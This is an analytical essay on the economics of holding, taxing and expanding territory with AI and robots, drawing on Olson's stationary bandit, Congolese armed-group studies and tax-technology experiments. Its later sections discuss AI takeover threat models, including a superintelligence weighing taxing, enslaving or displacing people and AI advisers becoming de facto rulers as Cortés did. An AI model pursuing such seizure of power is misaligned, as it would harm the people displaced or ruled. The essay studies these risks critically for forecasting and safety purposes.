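The most useful evidence about a particular actor would be what happens after its soldiers leave a place. If machines held the position for months, despite jamming and serious attempts to retake it, that would be strong evidence that the actor could hold ground with few people, provided the count included operators and mechanics. Evidence of policing would include residents bringing their disputes to the actor's officials, or tax collectors travelling without an escort. Videos of successful assaults mislead because armies choose which ones to publish. Mission totals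 are also misleading, since most missions are deliveries. Maps can be worse, because they often shade an area as controlled when one side can do no more than shoot at anyone who enters it.

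## Whether the territory pays

An actor may be able to hold and police a territory that isn't worth the expense. Garrisons, robots, tax collectors and courts cost money every year, and a poor district may never bring in enough to cover them. Studies of armed groups and tax collectors suggest that control is profitable when a ruler expects to stay, can find out what people earn, and wants what they produce. AI could make incomes much easier to track, but it does less to make a ruler secure, and it might one day remove the ruler's need for what people produce.

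### The stationary bandit

In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson distinguished roving bandits from stationary bandits, who stay in one place and rule it. A roving bandit takes whatever he finds, since the next bandit would take anything he left. A stationary bandit gains by leaving his subjects enough to keep producing, because he can tax them again next year. Olson said such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the territory, because he takes a share of everything produced there and loses income when his subjects produce less.

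Suppose the people of a district would produce goods worth 100 a year if nobody taxed them, and that each percentage point of tax reduces the value of their output by 1.

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left to subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler's best rate is 50 percent, which yields 25 a year. Above that, he loses more from falling output than he gains from the higher rate.

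He could instead seize the whole 100 in the first year, before anyone has cut back, and get nothing afterwards. If he values one unit of next year's income at *d* today, a steady 25 a year is worth 25 / (1 − *d*), which equals 100 when *d* is 0.75. So seizing everything is better only if he values next year's income at less than 75 percent of this year's.

A ruler might plunder a district because he is impatient or because he fears losing it. Suppose he would normally value next year's income at 90 percent of the same income today. If he sees a one-in-five chance of losing the district by then, he values that income at only 72 percent, and he does better by plundering even though he is patient.

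The 25 is also revenue before costs. If soldiers and collectors cost 10 a year, he keeps 15 and has to value next year's income at 85 percent or more for ruling to beat plunder. If they cost more than 25, he loses money every year, and ruling can't beat plunder however patient he is. Machines that did the same work for 5 would lower the threshold to 80 percent, but if rivals could buy the same machines, he might be less likely to keep the district.

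The ruler also has some reason to protect his subjects. Suppose that policing the roads would raise potential output from 100 to 120. At a tax rate of 50 percent, actual output would rise from 50 to 60 and revenue from 25 to 30. He would pay up to 5 for the policing but would refuse to pay 8, even though the district's output would rise by 10.

In practice, the best tax rate is probably well below 50 percent in places where people can easily avoid paying. Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel (2021) found experimental evidence that weak enforcement limits how high a government can usefully set its tax rate. They estimate that a government would raise revenue by 61 percent if it set the best rate for its existing enforcement and only then improved enforcement, and by 77 percent if it set the rate with the better enforcement in mind.

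### Coltan and gold

The government had lost control of large areas of eastern Congo, and armed groups there, unlike Olson's bandit, often didn't know what people produced. This affected where they settled. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018) covers 239 villages and 411 nearby mining sites. Surveyors spent about a week in each village reconstructing its history since 1995, including who had attacked it, who had controlled it and which taxes people had paid.

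He then looked at what armed groups did when the world price of a local mineral jumped. The price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram in 2000, when processing firms expected a new games console to increase demand. It collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 and by 2012 was up to six times its earlier level. Congolese armed groups caused neither increase, so the timing works somewhat like an experiment.

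Coltan is much bulkier than gold. A miner might dig 20 kilograms of coltan in a day, and porters carried it out in bags of up to 75 kilograms. A day's gold weighed a few grams, and miners sometimes swallowed it to get it past inspectors.

When coltan became more valuable, armed groups took lasting control of the mines, protected the miners and taxed the ore on the road out. They did this mainly near airstrips, from which traders could export it. When gold became more valuable, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money. They sold permits to work in the mines, introduced poll and market taxes, and set up offices to collect the taxes and courts to settle disputes.

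When coltan prices were high, by contrast, armed groups in villages near coltan mines dismantled their tax offices and courts, presumably because a checkpoint at the mine earned them more for less work. The pattern resembles that of Latin American governments that relied on customs duties, though here it appeared within a few years and in individual villages.

Rebel groups can build extensive tax systems. In September 2017 the rebel group Nduma Defence of Congo-Renewed had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages, or about 16 taxpayers for each member. It carried out censuses, collected a monthly poll tax, held monopolies on beer and cigarette sales, and charged businesses 10 percent of their turnover, a rate it chose to compete with the government's.

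Villagers gained under some rulers but not others. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare by weddings, cattle purchases and migration into the village, and found it was higher under local militias and Congolese army units than where no armed group was in control. Armed groups that represented outside interests brought no such gain, although they too had an income to protect. The self-interest Olson describes may therefore be too weak to help subjects much unless the ruler also cares about them or depends on their goodwill. An AI-enabled company from abroad would resemble these outside groups more than a village militia.

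These results rely on people's memories of events up to two decades earlier, and the effects are moderate. A valuable district also attracts more rivals, even though it brings in more revenue. During the coltan boom, the share of coltan areas that armed groups attacked rose by 65 percentage points in 2000.

### Rebels who could no longer tax

That rivalry makes price booms a poor test of Olson's point about time horizons, because a boom raises the income from a place while making the place harder to keep. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) examines a cleaner case, in which an army suddenly ended a rebel group's ability to tax.

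From 2005 the Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda (FDLR) controlled most of Basile, a remote chiefdom in eastern Congo. It collected poll taxes in 94 percent of its villages and road tolls in 83 percent, and it ran courts. Households paid about $65 a year, which Henn and colleagues think was probably 7 to 11 percent of their income. Armed groups of any kind attacked these villages about half as often as others.

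In one area, village chiefs asked the FDLR for protection, and it sent five or six fighters to each village in weekly rotation. Heldring sorts theories of the state's origins into two clusters. In one, the powerful organize to take from the weak, and in the other, people organize to solve problems they can't solve alone. The villages of Basile partly fit both.

The villages also seem to have paid for their garrisons. The average village yielded $17,902 a year, or roughly $3,000 to $3,600 per fighter if a garrison typically had five or six. That excludes the cost of weapons and commanders, but it is a substantial sum in a place no car could reach.

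In 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations began an operation called Kimia II, sending some 30,000 troops against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The rebels left Basile almost without a fight and moved into the nearby forest. From there they robbed the villages they had once taxed. The chance that the FDLR would attack a given village in a given year rose from 7 to 24 percent, and the raids continued for four to five years.

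The raiders used informants to find valuables and avoided villages where soldiers were stationed, so they probably wanted goods, not revenge or reconquest. Before 2009, the same group had already pillaged villages outside its control while protecting those it taxed. This strongly supports Olson's theory, although the evidence from Basile itself comes from only 18 villages.

The operation also made the territory less profitable. State officers took over the collection of informal taxes and got $10,620 a year from each village, about 40 percent less than the rebels had. An actor that used drones to drive out a rival but left the villages unguarded could expect a similar drop, since the rival would still be nearby and would no longer have a reason to spare them. If the actor doubted it could stay, it too would have reason to take what it could and leave.

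### What technology adds to collection

Revenue depends on tax collectors as well as security, and collectors are expensive in the places a new actor could most easily take. *Tax Productivity and Economic Development* (Goyal, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) found, using evidence from 100 countries, that the richest countries collect about ten times as much tax per dollar spent on collection as the poorest.

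Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Technology and Tax Capacity*, surveyed all 216 local governments in Ghana and found that collectors' salaries alone took up an average of 64.1 percent of what they collected. At that cost, the ruler in the illustrative district would keep 9 of his 25. Only about a quarter of properties had an official address, so fewer than half of property tax bills were delivered. Only three in ten of the owners who received a bill paid it.

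Dzansi and colleagues then ran an experiment in Madina, a municipality in Greater Accra. They gave 28 collectors a tablet with a map that located each property, while another 28 worked without one. Each collector had about 135 bills and six weeks to deliver them and collect the money. Those with tablets delivered 27 percent more bills and brought in 103 percent more revenue.

Better navigation explains the extra deliveries but not the doubling of revenue. Dzansi and colleagues think that collectors used the time they saved to learn which households were willing and able to pay, and concentrated on those. Payments rose mainly among better-off households. Residents also reported more bribery in the areas where collectors had tablets, especially among the poor, so the tablets may have helped collectors take bribes as well as raise revenue for the municipality.

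A collector without a tablet brought in only 829 cedis, or about $130, over the six weeks, and the tablet added roughly another $137. That gain may be too small to cover the cost of the tablets and the map behind them. A smaller pilot in 2019 found a similar increase of 79 percent, so the result is probably not due to chance in a sample of 56 collectors.

Algorithms may value property better than officials do. For *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026), Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr worked with Senegal's tax administration on a census of more than 41,600 properties in Dakar. They randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods to have their properties valued either by officials using their own judgment or by an algorithm using satellite images and features that officials had recorded on site. Professional assessors separately valued 2,289 properties as a benchmark.

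The algorithm reduced the average gap between official and market values by 45 percent. A simpler version, which used only location and built area and needed no input from the officials, reduced it by 56 percent. It did better because officials had entered some features wrongly. Owners of the most expensive fifth of properties would have paid 1.7 percent of their property's annual rental value under the officials' valuations and 6.6 percent under the simpler algorithm, compared with the legal rate of 8.6 percent.

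Officials undervalued expensive homes even when Knebelmann and colleagues showed them photographs and they had nothing to gain, so corruption was not the main reason for the mistake. The officials did keep an advantage with the cheapest properties, particularly when they had met the owner.

Each unit of money spent on the simpler algorithm's valuations led to 35 units of tax paid, compared with 8.5 for the officials' valuations. These figures exclude the cost of collection, which a different agency handled. In the areas studied, only an estimated 9 percent of owners had been paying the tax. Taxpayers in Dakar didn't object to the algorithm, but the test of their willingness to pay used hypothetical bills, and they were responding to their own government. People living under an occupier might react differently.

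*Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports another Senegalese experiment, in which inspectors chose half of the country's annual tax audits and a risk-scoring formula chose the other half. The formula's audits uncovered 89 percent less evasion. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest a likely reason why the two experiments differed. Their algorithm learned from 4,916 professional valuations, but nobody had a record of true tax evasion from which to build the audit formula. A new ruler would often lack such a record too, because people who hide income leave few examples to learn from.

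People find it harder to hide what they can pay from their neighbours than from the state. *Local Elites as State Capacity* (Balán, Bergeron and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in a Congolese city with 45,162 properties, where the government randomly assigned neighbourhoods to have property tax collected by state collectors or local chiefs. Compared with state collectors, chiefs raised the share of owners who paid by 3.2 percentage points and revenue by 44 percent, but they also took more bribes.

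The chiefs knew better than state collectors which households to visit, though they were no more persuasive once there. Balán and colleagues could tell because state collectors in some neighbourhoods consulted the chiefs before setting out. A ruler might therefore buy or extract the chiefs' knowledge without letting them collect the taxes, and software could store it and combine it with phone or payment records. But the chiefs would still have to cooperate, and they could lie if they wanted the ruler to fail.

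None of these experiments tested AI agents like those of 2026, which could also write to taxpayers, answer their questions and check their accounts. Such agents would probably do better than the tablets and formulas. But every experiment took place under an established government, with courts and at least some acceptance of its right to tax. The experiments therefore show how much technology adds to an existing tax system, not whether it can replace one.

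### Thompson's patient superintelligence

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) applies Olson's reasoning about human rulers to a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that gives no weight to human welfare. He argues that even such a system would probably tax people rather than ruin them.

In his example the system wants zinc, which people own. He first supposes that people can punish it for stealing, and then that they can only flee to a rival system. In the case closest to Olson's, they can do neither. The system can still trade with them, steal everything or tax them. Trade is never its best choice, because taxing gets the zinc without payment. Let *S* be what it gains by stealing everything in the first year, *s* what stealing brings in each later year, and *T* the yearly tax. Taxing is better when

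*d* (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With Olson's illustrative figures, *S* is 100, *T* is 25 and *s* is 0, so *d* must again be at least 0.75. If the system could still steal 10 a year from a ruined population, *d* would have to be at least 0.83.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He also warns against training AI systems to care only about the near term, which some safety researchers have proposed as a way to discourage power-seeking. If such a system became powerful anyway, it would have more reason to plunder.

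He thinks even a system with only one chance to take anything might hold back. People who expect theft can produce just enough to live on, so the system has to pay them in advance to get more.

This is limited reassurance. Thompson accepts that his ruler might enslave people and argues only that it would keep them healthy enough to work. He also infers a long time horizon from a long lifespan, but a system that could run for centuries may still expect its developers to shut it down next month, or a newer system to displace it. The FDLR's fighters had a shorter time horizon in 2009 because they lost the villages, not because they became less patient.

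The argument depends most heavily on Thompson's assumption that *T* is larger than *s*, meaning that a taxed population yields the system more each year than a ruined one. He defends this with comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at mining zinc, but its computing power would be more valuable elsewhere, so it would leave the mining to them.

That reasoning works while machines are scarce. If the system can easily build more of them, it doesn't have to choose between mining zinc and doing something else. People also occupy land and use energy and food, which the comparative advantage argument leaves out. Suppose that machines on the same land would yield 40 a year after expenses, while taxing the inhabitants yields 25. Now *s* is larger than *T*, and clearing the land is better at any value of *d*. Patience makes this worse for the inhabitants, because a patient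 system gives more weight to the later years of 40.

A system would need mines, power stations and factories that run without people before it could reach that point. Until then, it would have the reason Thompson gives for keeping its workforce productive. His model may therefore describe a period of dependence better than a permanent arrangement.

Thompson thinks a system that needs nothing from humans would have little reason to steal, and that people could pay it to limit any incidental harm to them. It is unclear what they would pay with. A system with no use for human labour may still want the land and electricity that people use.

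The same change could reach human rulers earlier and more gradually. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) warn that if AI displaces workers, governments will get most of their revenue from AI capital. They borrow a formula for the largest share of national income that a government can raise by taxing labour, (1 − *a*) / (1 + *e*(1 − *a*)), where *a* is capital's share of income and *e* measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. If *e* is 1, again for illustration, the maximum falls from 37.5 percent of national income when capital's share is 40 percent to about 9 percent when capital's share is 90 percent.

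A ruler could then draw revenue from a territory mainly through its data centres and power stations. Like coltan, these are bulky and hard to hide, and a small staff can watch them. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the use of AI models that cloud companies would help to collect, since they already record how customers use their servers. A ruler who held a few important data centres or power stations could tax in much the same way, at least until customers moved their work elsewhere.

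### Income that needs no land

Some actors can raise money without controlling territory. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Property tax in the Dakar region brought in $10.9 million in 2022, which Knebelmann and colleagues put at around 7 percent of its potential. The theft equaled about 580 years of that revenue, or 40 years if every owner had paid in full.

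The thieves needed no garrison or tax office, but they did need months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, as Futurism reported in November 2026 from Binance's own investigation. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps required no AI. The theft is therefore good evidence of how much an actor can earn without ruling anyone, but weak evidence that AI has enabled newcomers to earn money this way.

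Theft on this scale is roving banditry. The thieves have no stake in Binance's future and can't count on robbing it again next year, when its defences will presumably be better. They also have to convert the stolen currency into money they can spend while exchanges and police try to freeze it. An army paid monthly needs steadier income, though a large enough reserve could cover several bad years.

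Land can still be useful to a thief as a refuge. Hackers who work for a government have little to fear from its police, but a group without such protection has to hide its people and equipment inside other countries. A small, poor territory might work as well as a rich one as a hiding place, and its owner would have little reason to tax or improve it. An AI-controlled actor may need even less territory, since it could pay for computers and electricity through companies that don't know who their customer is. It would have reason to rule a population only if it wanted something that money could not easily buy, such as a secure site for its own power stations and factories.

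The best evidence that a territory pays would be several years of accounts comparing revenue with the cost of soldiers, machines, repairs and tax collectors, with local taxes listed separately from outside income. Few actors would publish these, but their behaviour offers clues. Rulers probably expect to stay and profit if they keep tax rates predictable and spend on roads or irrigation that will take years to repay, but probably not if they strip the territory of machinery and livestock. First-year revenue is misleading because it may be mostly loot, which is a one-time gain. Tax rolls are also misleading because an algorithm can value every house in a city before any owner has paid.

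## How fast force, land and revenue could build on each other

A ruler whose territory brings in more than it costs to rule can spend the surplus on more force and take more land. AI could greatly speed up this cycle by making force cheaper, but much of the gain would disappear if machines held less land than soldiers do or if revenue came in late. An actor can grow faster than its revenue allows by winning over existing armies, as the Spanish did in Mexico. It might also build factories that produce more factories, and then it may have little use for anyone else's land.

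### A model of the cycle

Suppose a unit of force, meaning some mix of soldiers, machines and officials, costs 100 to create and 20 a year to keep, and holds land that yields 30 a year. Each unit leaves a surplus of 10, which pays for a tenth of another unit. The force therefore grows by 10 percent a year and doubles in about seven years. If *c* is the cost of creating a unit, *k* its upkeep and *y* its yield, yearly growth is

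(*y* − *k*) / *c*.

The numbers are invented, but the formula shows where AI would matter. Halving either cost alone raises growth to 20 percent. Halving both raises it to 40 percent, because the surplus grows to 20 while the price of a new unit falls to 50.

| Case | Cost of a unit | Upkeep | Yield | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 20 | 30 | 10% | 7.3 years |
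| Both costs halved | 50 | 10 | 30 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Halved, but the same land needs twice the units | 50 | 10 | 15 | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Halved, but the surplus arrives a year late | 50 | 10 | 30 | 31% | 2.6 years |
| Halved, but unrest cuts the yield | 50 | 10 | 8 | −20% | Never |

An actor that began with 1 percent of a country's land and expanded its holdings by 10 percent a year would need about 48 years to take the whole country. At 40 percent a year, it would need about 14 years.

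If machines cost half as much as soldiers but hold only half as much land, territory grows no faster than it would with soldiers. This could easily happen, since soldiers in Ukraine still did most of the work of holding ground even where robots led the attack.

A delay slows a fast cycle more than a slow one. Waiting a year for the surplus cuts growth from 40 percent to 31 in a fast cycle, but only from 10 percent to about 9 in the starting case. An actor that used AI to speed up everything else would therefore be held back by delays that a Renaissance prince could ignore.

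Unrest can reverse the cycle. If each unit costs 10 to keep and brings in only 8, an actor without savings can pay for four-fifths of its force. If it gives up the land the other fifth held and the unrest continues, it loses a fifth of its remaining force the next year.

Growth would probably be slower in practice than in these figures. The model assumes that the actor reinvests its whole surplus, which Lane's prince had no obligation to do, and that the next district is as rich and as poorly defended as the last one. Rivals could also buy the same machines, and the actor would then need more units to beat them.

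### Fast steps and slow ones

AI is most likely to speed up the steps that are information work, such as designing weapons, planning supply and keeping tax records. Binder (2026) says in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, so an actor with good models could probably revise its drone software very quickly. AI could also help existing factories produce more, but building new ones takes longer.

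Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that, with unlimited money, building a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. American firms could convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Even in the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. The factory estimates assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the work, so advanced AI might make it faster.

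Some machines would also be available in large numbers sooner than others. The world made about 16 million drones in 2025 but only 16,000 humanoid robots. Denain and Rivière thought that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, but only 1.5 to 3 million humanoids. The main obstacle for humanoids is the supply of precision gears for their joints. If Denain and Rivière are right, machines that can deny ground to an enemy will become plentiful well before machines that can search a house or repair a vehicle.

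Other steps depend on seasons and people. Even if software calculates a harvest tax quickly, farmers can't pay it until the harvest. Pacifying a district can take years. In Basile, the displaced rebels kept raiding for four or five.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this kind of mismatch asymmetric acceleration. They compare a tenfold speed-up in technology to a world in which technology advances as usual but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They worry that governments would make bad decisions in a hurry, but the comparison also applies to taxpayers. People learn whether a new ruler keeps his promises by watching him over several years, and faster computers don't speed that up.

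How much AI speeds up the whole cycle depends on how much time goes to steps that AI does not speed up. Suppose one cycle takes five years, with one year spent on information work and production and four on everything else. Making information work and production ten times faster would shorten the cycle only to 4.1 years. If they took four of the five years instead, the same speedup would shorten it to 1.4 years. The first case seems closer to the historical record for a populated territory that an actor means to tax.

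### Five hundred men in Mexico

Some conquerors have grown much faster than any row of the table shows. Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that small groups with modest advantages had taken whole empires, so an AI system might not need overwhelming technology to do the same. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and captured the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage at their first meeting. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand men, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

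Steel armour, horses and guns helped the Spanish, but Kokotajlo doubted that 500 local warriors with the same equipment would have taken Mexico. He thought the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of this sort of conquest and the people they attacked did not.

Readers objected that the conquests owed much to disease. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in both American empires. Before Pizarro arrived, it had also killed the Inca emperor and his heir, and their deaths set off a civil war. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but he changed his mind after reading three long histories. He pointed out that plague played no part in Albuquerque's success. He also argued that the empires would still have vastly outnumbered the Spanish even after losing nine-tenths of their people.

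That last argument is weak, because an epidemic that kills a ruler and much of his court damages a government more than you would expect from the number of survivors. Albuquerque is also a poor comparison for ruling territory, since he wanted ports. The timing in Mexico is better evidence for Kokotajlo's view, because Cortés had found allies and taken the Aztec emperor hostage before smallpox spread.

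Kokotajlo also writes that the conquests were more or less complete without support from home, but his account partly contradicts this. Cortés defeated a rival Spanish force, about twice the size of his own, that came to arrest him, and he took the survivors into his army. He had about 1,000 Spaniards at the final assault on the capital, so at least half of them must have arrived after he did.

Between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies fought beside them. Sharman's *Myths of military revolution* argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded overseas by gaining local support and, especially, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. These expeditions lacked the armies and tactics that supposedly transformed war in Europe. Deference seems to describe the Portuguese in Asia better than the Spanish in Mexico, but Sharman and Kokotajlo largely agree on the role of allies.

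The three cases also leave out the failures. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo, answering a question about them after a talk, guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. He added that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly ended the same way.

### Whether the conquered became soldiers

In the same talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. A participant in the written discussion doubted that conquest builds on itself this way. They argued that a newly conquered region costs about as much as it brings in, or more, for roughly a generation, because the conqueror has to leave troops there and can't recruit many of the inhabitants as soldiers. Kokotajlo answered that native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army, and that Cortés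 sent native armies against neighbouring peoples as soon as the Aztecs had fallen.

Another participant replied that most of these allies were not conquered people. Mexico contained many peoples who were hostile to each other, and some wanted help against the Aztecs. The Spanish also left local rulers in place for years and collected tribute through them. The sceptic concluded that an invader can find support on first entering a region, but that this doesn't show that one conquest provides the means for the next. Others pointed out that Spain extracted great wealth from the Americas within a generation, and that empires would never have grown if ruling usually cost more than it brought in.

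The sceptic seems right about how Cortés's army grew so fast. It became more than 160 times larger in two years, which no tax system could have paid for. At 40 percent a year, it would not quite have doubled. Cortés gained armies that other people had already raised, armed and fed, in return for little more than promises.

Plunder can have a similar effect. If taking a district brings in loot worth 50, enough to buy a unit in the cheaper case, expansion pays for itself and tax revenue no longer limits its pace. This lasts only while there are rich places left to seize, and plunder leaves the ruler with poorer subjects to tax.

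An AI-enabled actor could grow as Cortés did if it entered a divided country and convinced one side that it would win. Kokotajlo imagines a faction with AI advisers defeating one without them, and the advisers somehow becoming the real rulers by the end of the conflict. AI might well help an actor find and coordinate allies, but allies have their own aims. Some of the city-states that joined Cortés later abandoned him, and potential allies today can read how the Spanish broke their treaties afterwards.

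Bringing down a government was also much quicker than replacing it. The Spanish did not fully control Peru until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

### Robots that build robots

An actor might also grow without allies or new subjects. If robots could do all the work of making robots, factories and power stations, production could expand without more workers. Some researchers call this an industrial explosion. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, to the idea that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold.

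Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that physical capital would double about once a year after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the cognitive work people do. The estimate assumes that machines take over physical work too. Forethought thinks doubling could take only weeks once technology is near its physical limits.

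Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, reached a similar figure using government tables that show what each of about 400 American industries buys from the others. He added how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out, then replaced all the workers in the model with robots and computers. He then calculated how fast the system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. With factories running at emergency rates, it doubled in about ten and a half months.

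The cost of robots hardly affects how fast the economy doubles. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years, even with factories running at their present pace.

Other changes affect the doubling time more. Binder found that it would lengthen to about two years if the economy saved a moderate share of its output and consumed the rest. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would also bring it closer to two years than one. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates a shorter doubling time, four to eight months, for an economy that redesigns its production around cheap machine labour.

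All these figures apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Today's economies make too many consumer goods and services and too few machine tools. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time after AGI arrives, and electricity generation to take about four.

The calculations assume that AI and robots can do all the necessary work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. He adds that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. A comment posted with Forethought's podcast episode on the subject rightly notes that his analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* thought the chip industry might be complex enough to hold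 everything else back. Binder was sceptical but had not looked into it in detail.

### Growth at home or conquest

If an economy could double every year, conquest would usually be a poor investment. An actor who put 50 into the cheaper version of the conquest cycle would have about 137 after three years. The same 50 invested in factories that double yearly would grow to 400 without any fighting.

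Forethought asks whether one country could become dominant this way without attacking anyone. A head start gives only a fixed advantage. If every country's output doubled yearly, a country with a two-year lead would always produce four times what it would have without the lead, but it would grow no faster than its rivals. To keep pulling ahead, it would need growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. A country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could then outgrow everyone else, even if the others traded among themselves. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and Forethought calculates that a rise like Britain's in the Industrial Revolution would bring its share to about 70 percent.

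Forethought is most convinced by the objection that rivals can copy. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign manufacturers, who would then own many of the new robots. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by a group that had seized power. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* is less worried about copying, and argues that even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

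A company would have a harder time. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of it and nine months before rivals caught up in AI would have to double its holdings every month to overtake the rest of the world.

So growth at home would remove much of the economic motive for conquest, but only for an actor that already had factories, energy and very capable AI. An armed group in the countryside has none of these and would have to capture a working economy first. Even a strong industrial actor might want a particular site or power supply, and in the early years it might find it faster to seize assets than to build them. If electricity generation takes four years to double, it grows by about 19 percent a year, less than half the pace of the cheaper conquest cycle. A captured power station can supply electricity at once, if the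 fighting has not wrecked it and its staff stay.

Growth would also make conquest cheaper. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in weapons of every kind and to need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A government in that position could afford to take land for security or prestige even if the land never paid for itself. Its neighbours might anticipate this and act before it was ready.

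The best evidence of a self-reinforcing cycle in a real case would be several rounds of expansion in which taxes from one district paid for the force that took the next, with a shorter wait each time. Fast growth in an actor's first year is weak evidence, because allies, loot or a patron can make a force grow quickly once. For growth at home, it would help to know what share of the new factories and power stations had been built by robots, and how many essential parts were still imported. Fast growth from a small base is misleading. Humanoid production was doubling every six months in 2025, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

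## Whether the ruler still needs people

If machines could do the fighting, the paperwork and most of the productive work, a ruler could run the extraction-coercion cycle without the soldiers, officials and taxpayers earlier rulers depended on. Several writers expect this to remove rulers' main reason for treating their subjects well. But great powers have come to need fewer soldiers before, and did not take people's rights away. A ruler who can do without most people may also depend heavily on a few, and it is doubtful whether a government that never has to bargain would last.

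### The mass army

Great powers fielded armies of millions for only about a century. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) collected figures on the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The table gives averages for the years when those powers were at war.

| Century | Average size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
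| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Military forces grew in every century, but the share of the population under arms hardly changed before 1900. Onorato and colleagues think supply limited that share. Soldiers could walk to a war, but an army that lived off the land starved if it stayed in one place for long. Railways let governments feed millions of soldiers, and the telegraph let generals command them.

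France made the first major military use of railways in 1859. From that year on, the powers' wartime forces were about 2 million larger on average, and the share of the population serving in them was about 2 percentage points higher. There was no comparable jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. After 1970, when guided missiles could destroy distant targets with few people, the share of the population serving fell back to about its level before the railways.

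The evidence on railways is stronger than the evidence on missiles. Countries with more track mobilized more people. That could be because governments that wanted large armies built more railways, but research that Onorato and colleagues cite found that governments expecting war tended to nationalize their railways rather than extend them. They have no similar evidence for missiles, and great powers have fought few wars since 1970. Nuclear weapons could also explain part of the decline in mobilization.

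Railways probably also changed who served in armies. Several governments had conscripted men since the seventeenth century, but the rich could usually claim an exemption or pay a substitute. Austria closed these loopholes in 1868 and Russia did so in 1874. France closed them permanently in 1905. Armies then started taking the sons of rich and influential people, who were in a better position to ask for something in return.

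*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and reports that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. One explanation is that the vote made a government's promises believable. Without elections, a ruler could promise soldiers' families a pension and break his word after the war, but voters could punish a government that did so.

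Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, but neither took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. If rulers had extended rights only because they needed soldiers, they would have withdrawn those rights when the need passed. Von Knebel notes that more people live under democratic government now than ever, though 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023. Either rights outlast the need that led rulers to grant them, or governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

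Rulers who hired foreign soldiers, as the Dutch Republic did for about half of its troops, still needed taxpayers. A ruler who bought robots would need them too. AI might also replace the taxpayers, which would be more serious.

### When machines earn the revenue

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them. Elections make this dependence visible, but governments also need people to earn taxable income, staff the police and apply the law. Even a dictator can't antagonize the people who guard him. Some autocracies that needed skilled workers, such as South Korea and Taiwan, invested in education and became democracies about two generations later.

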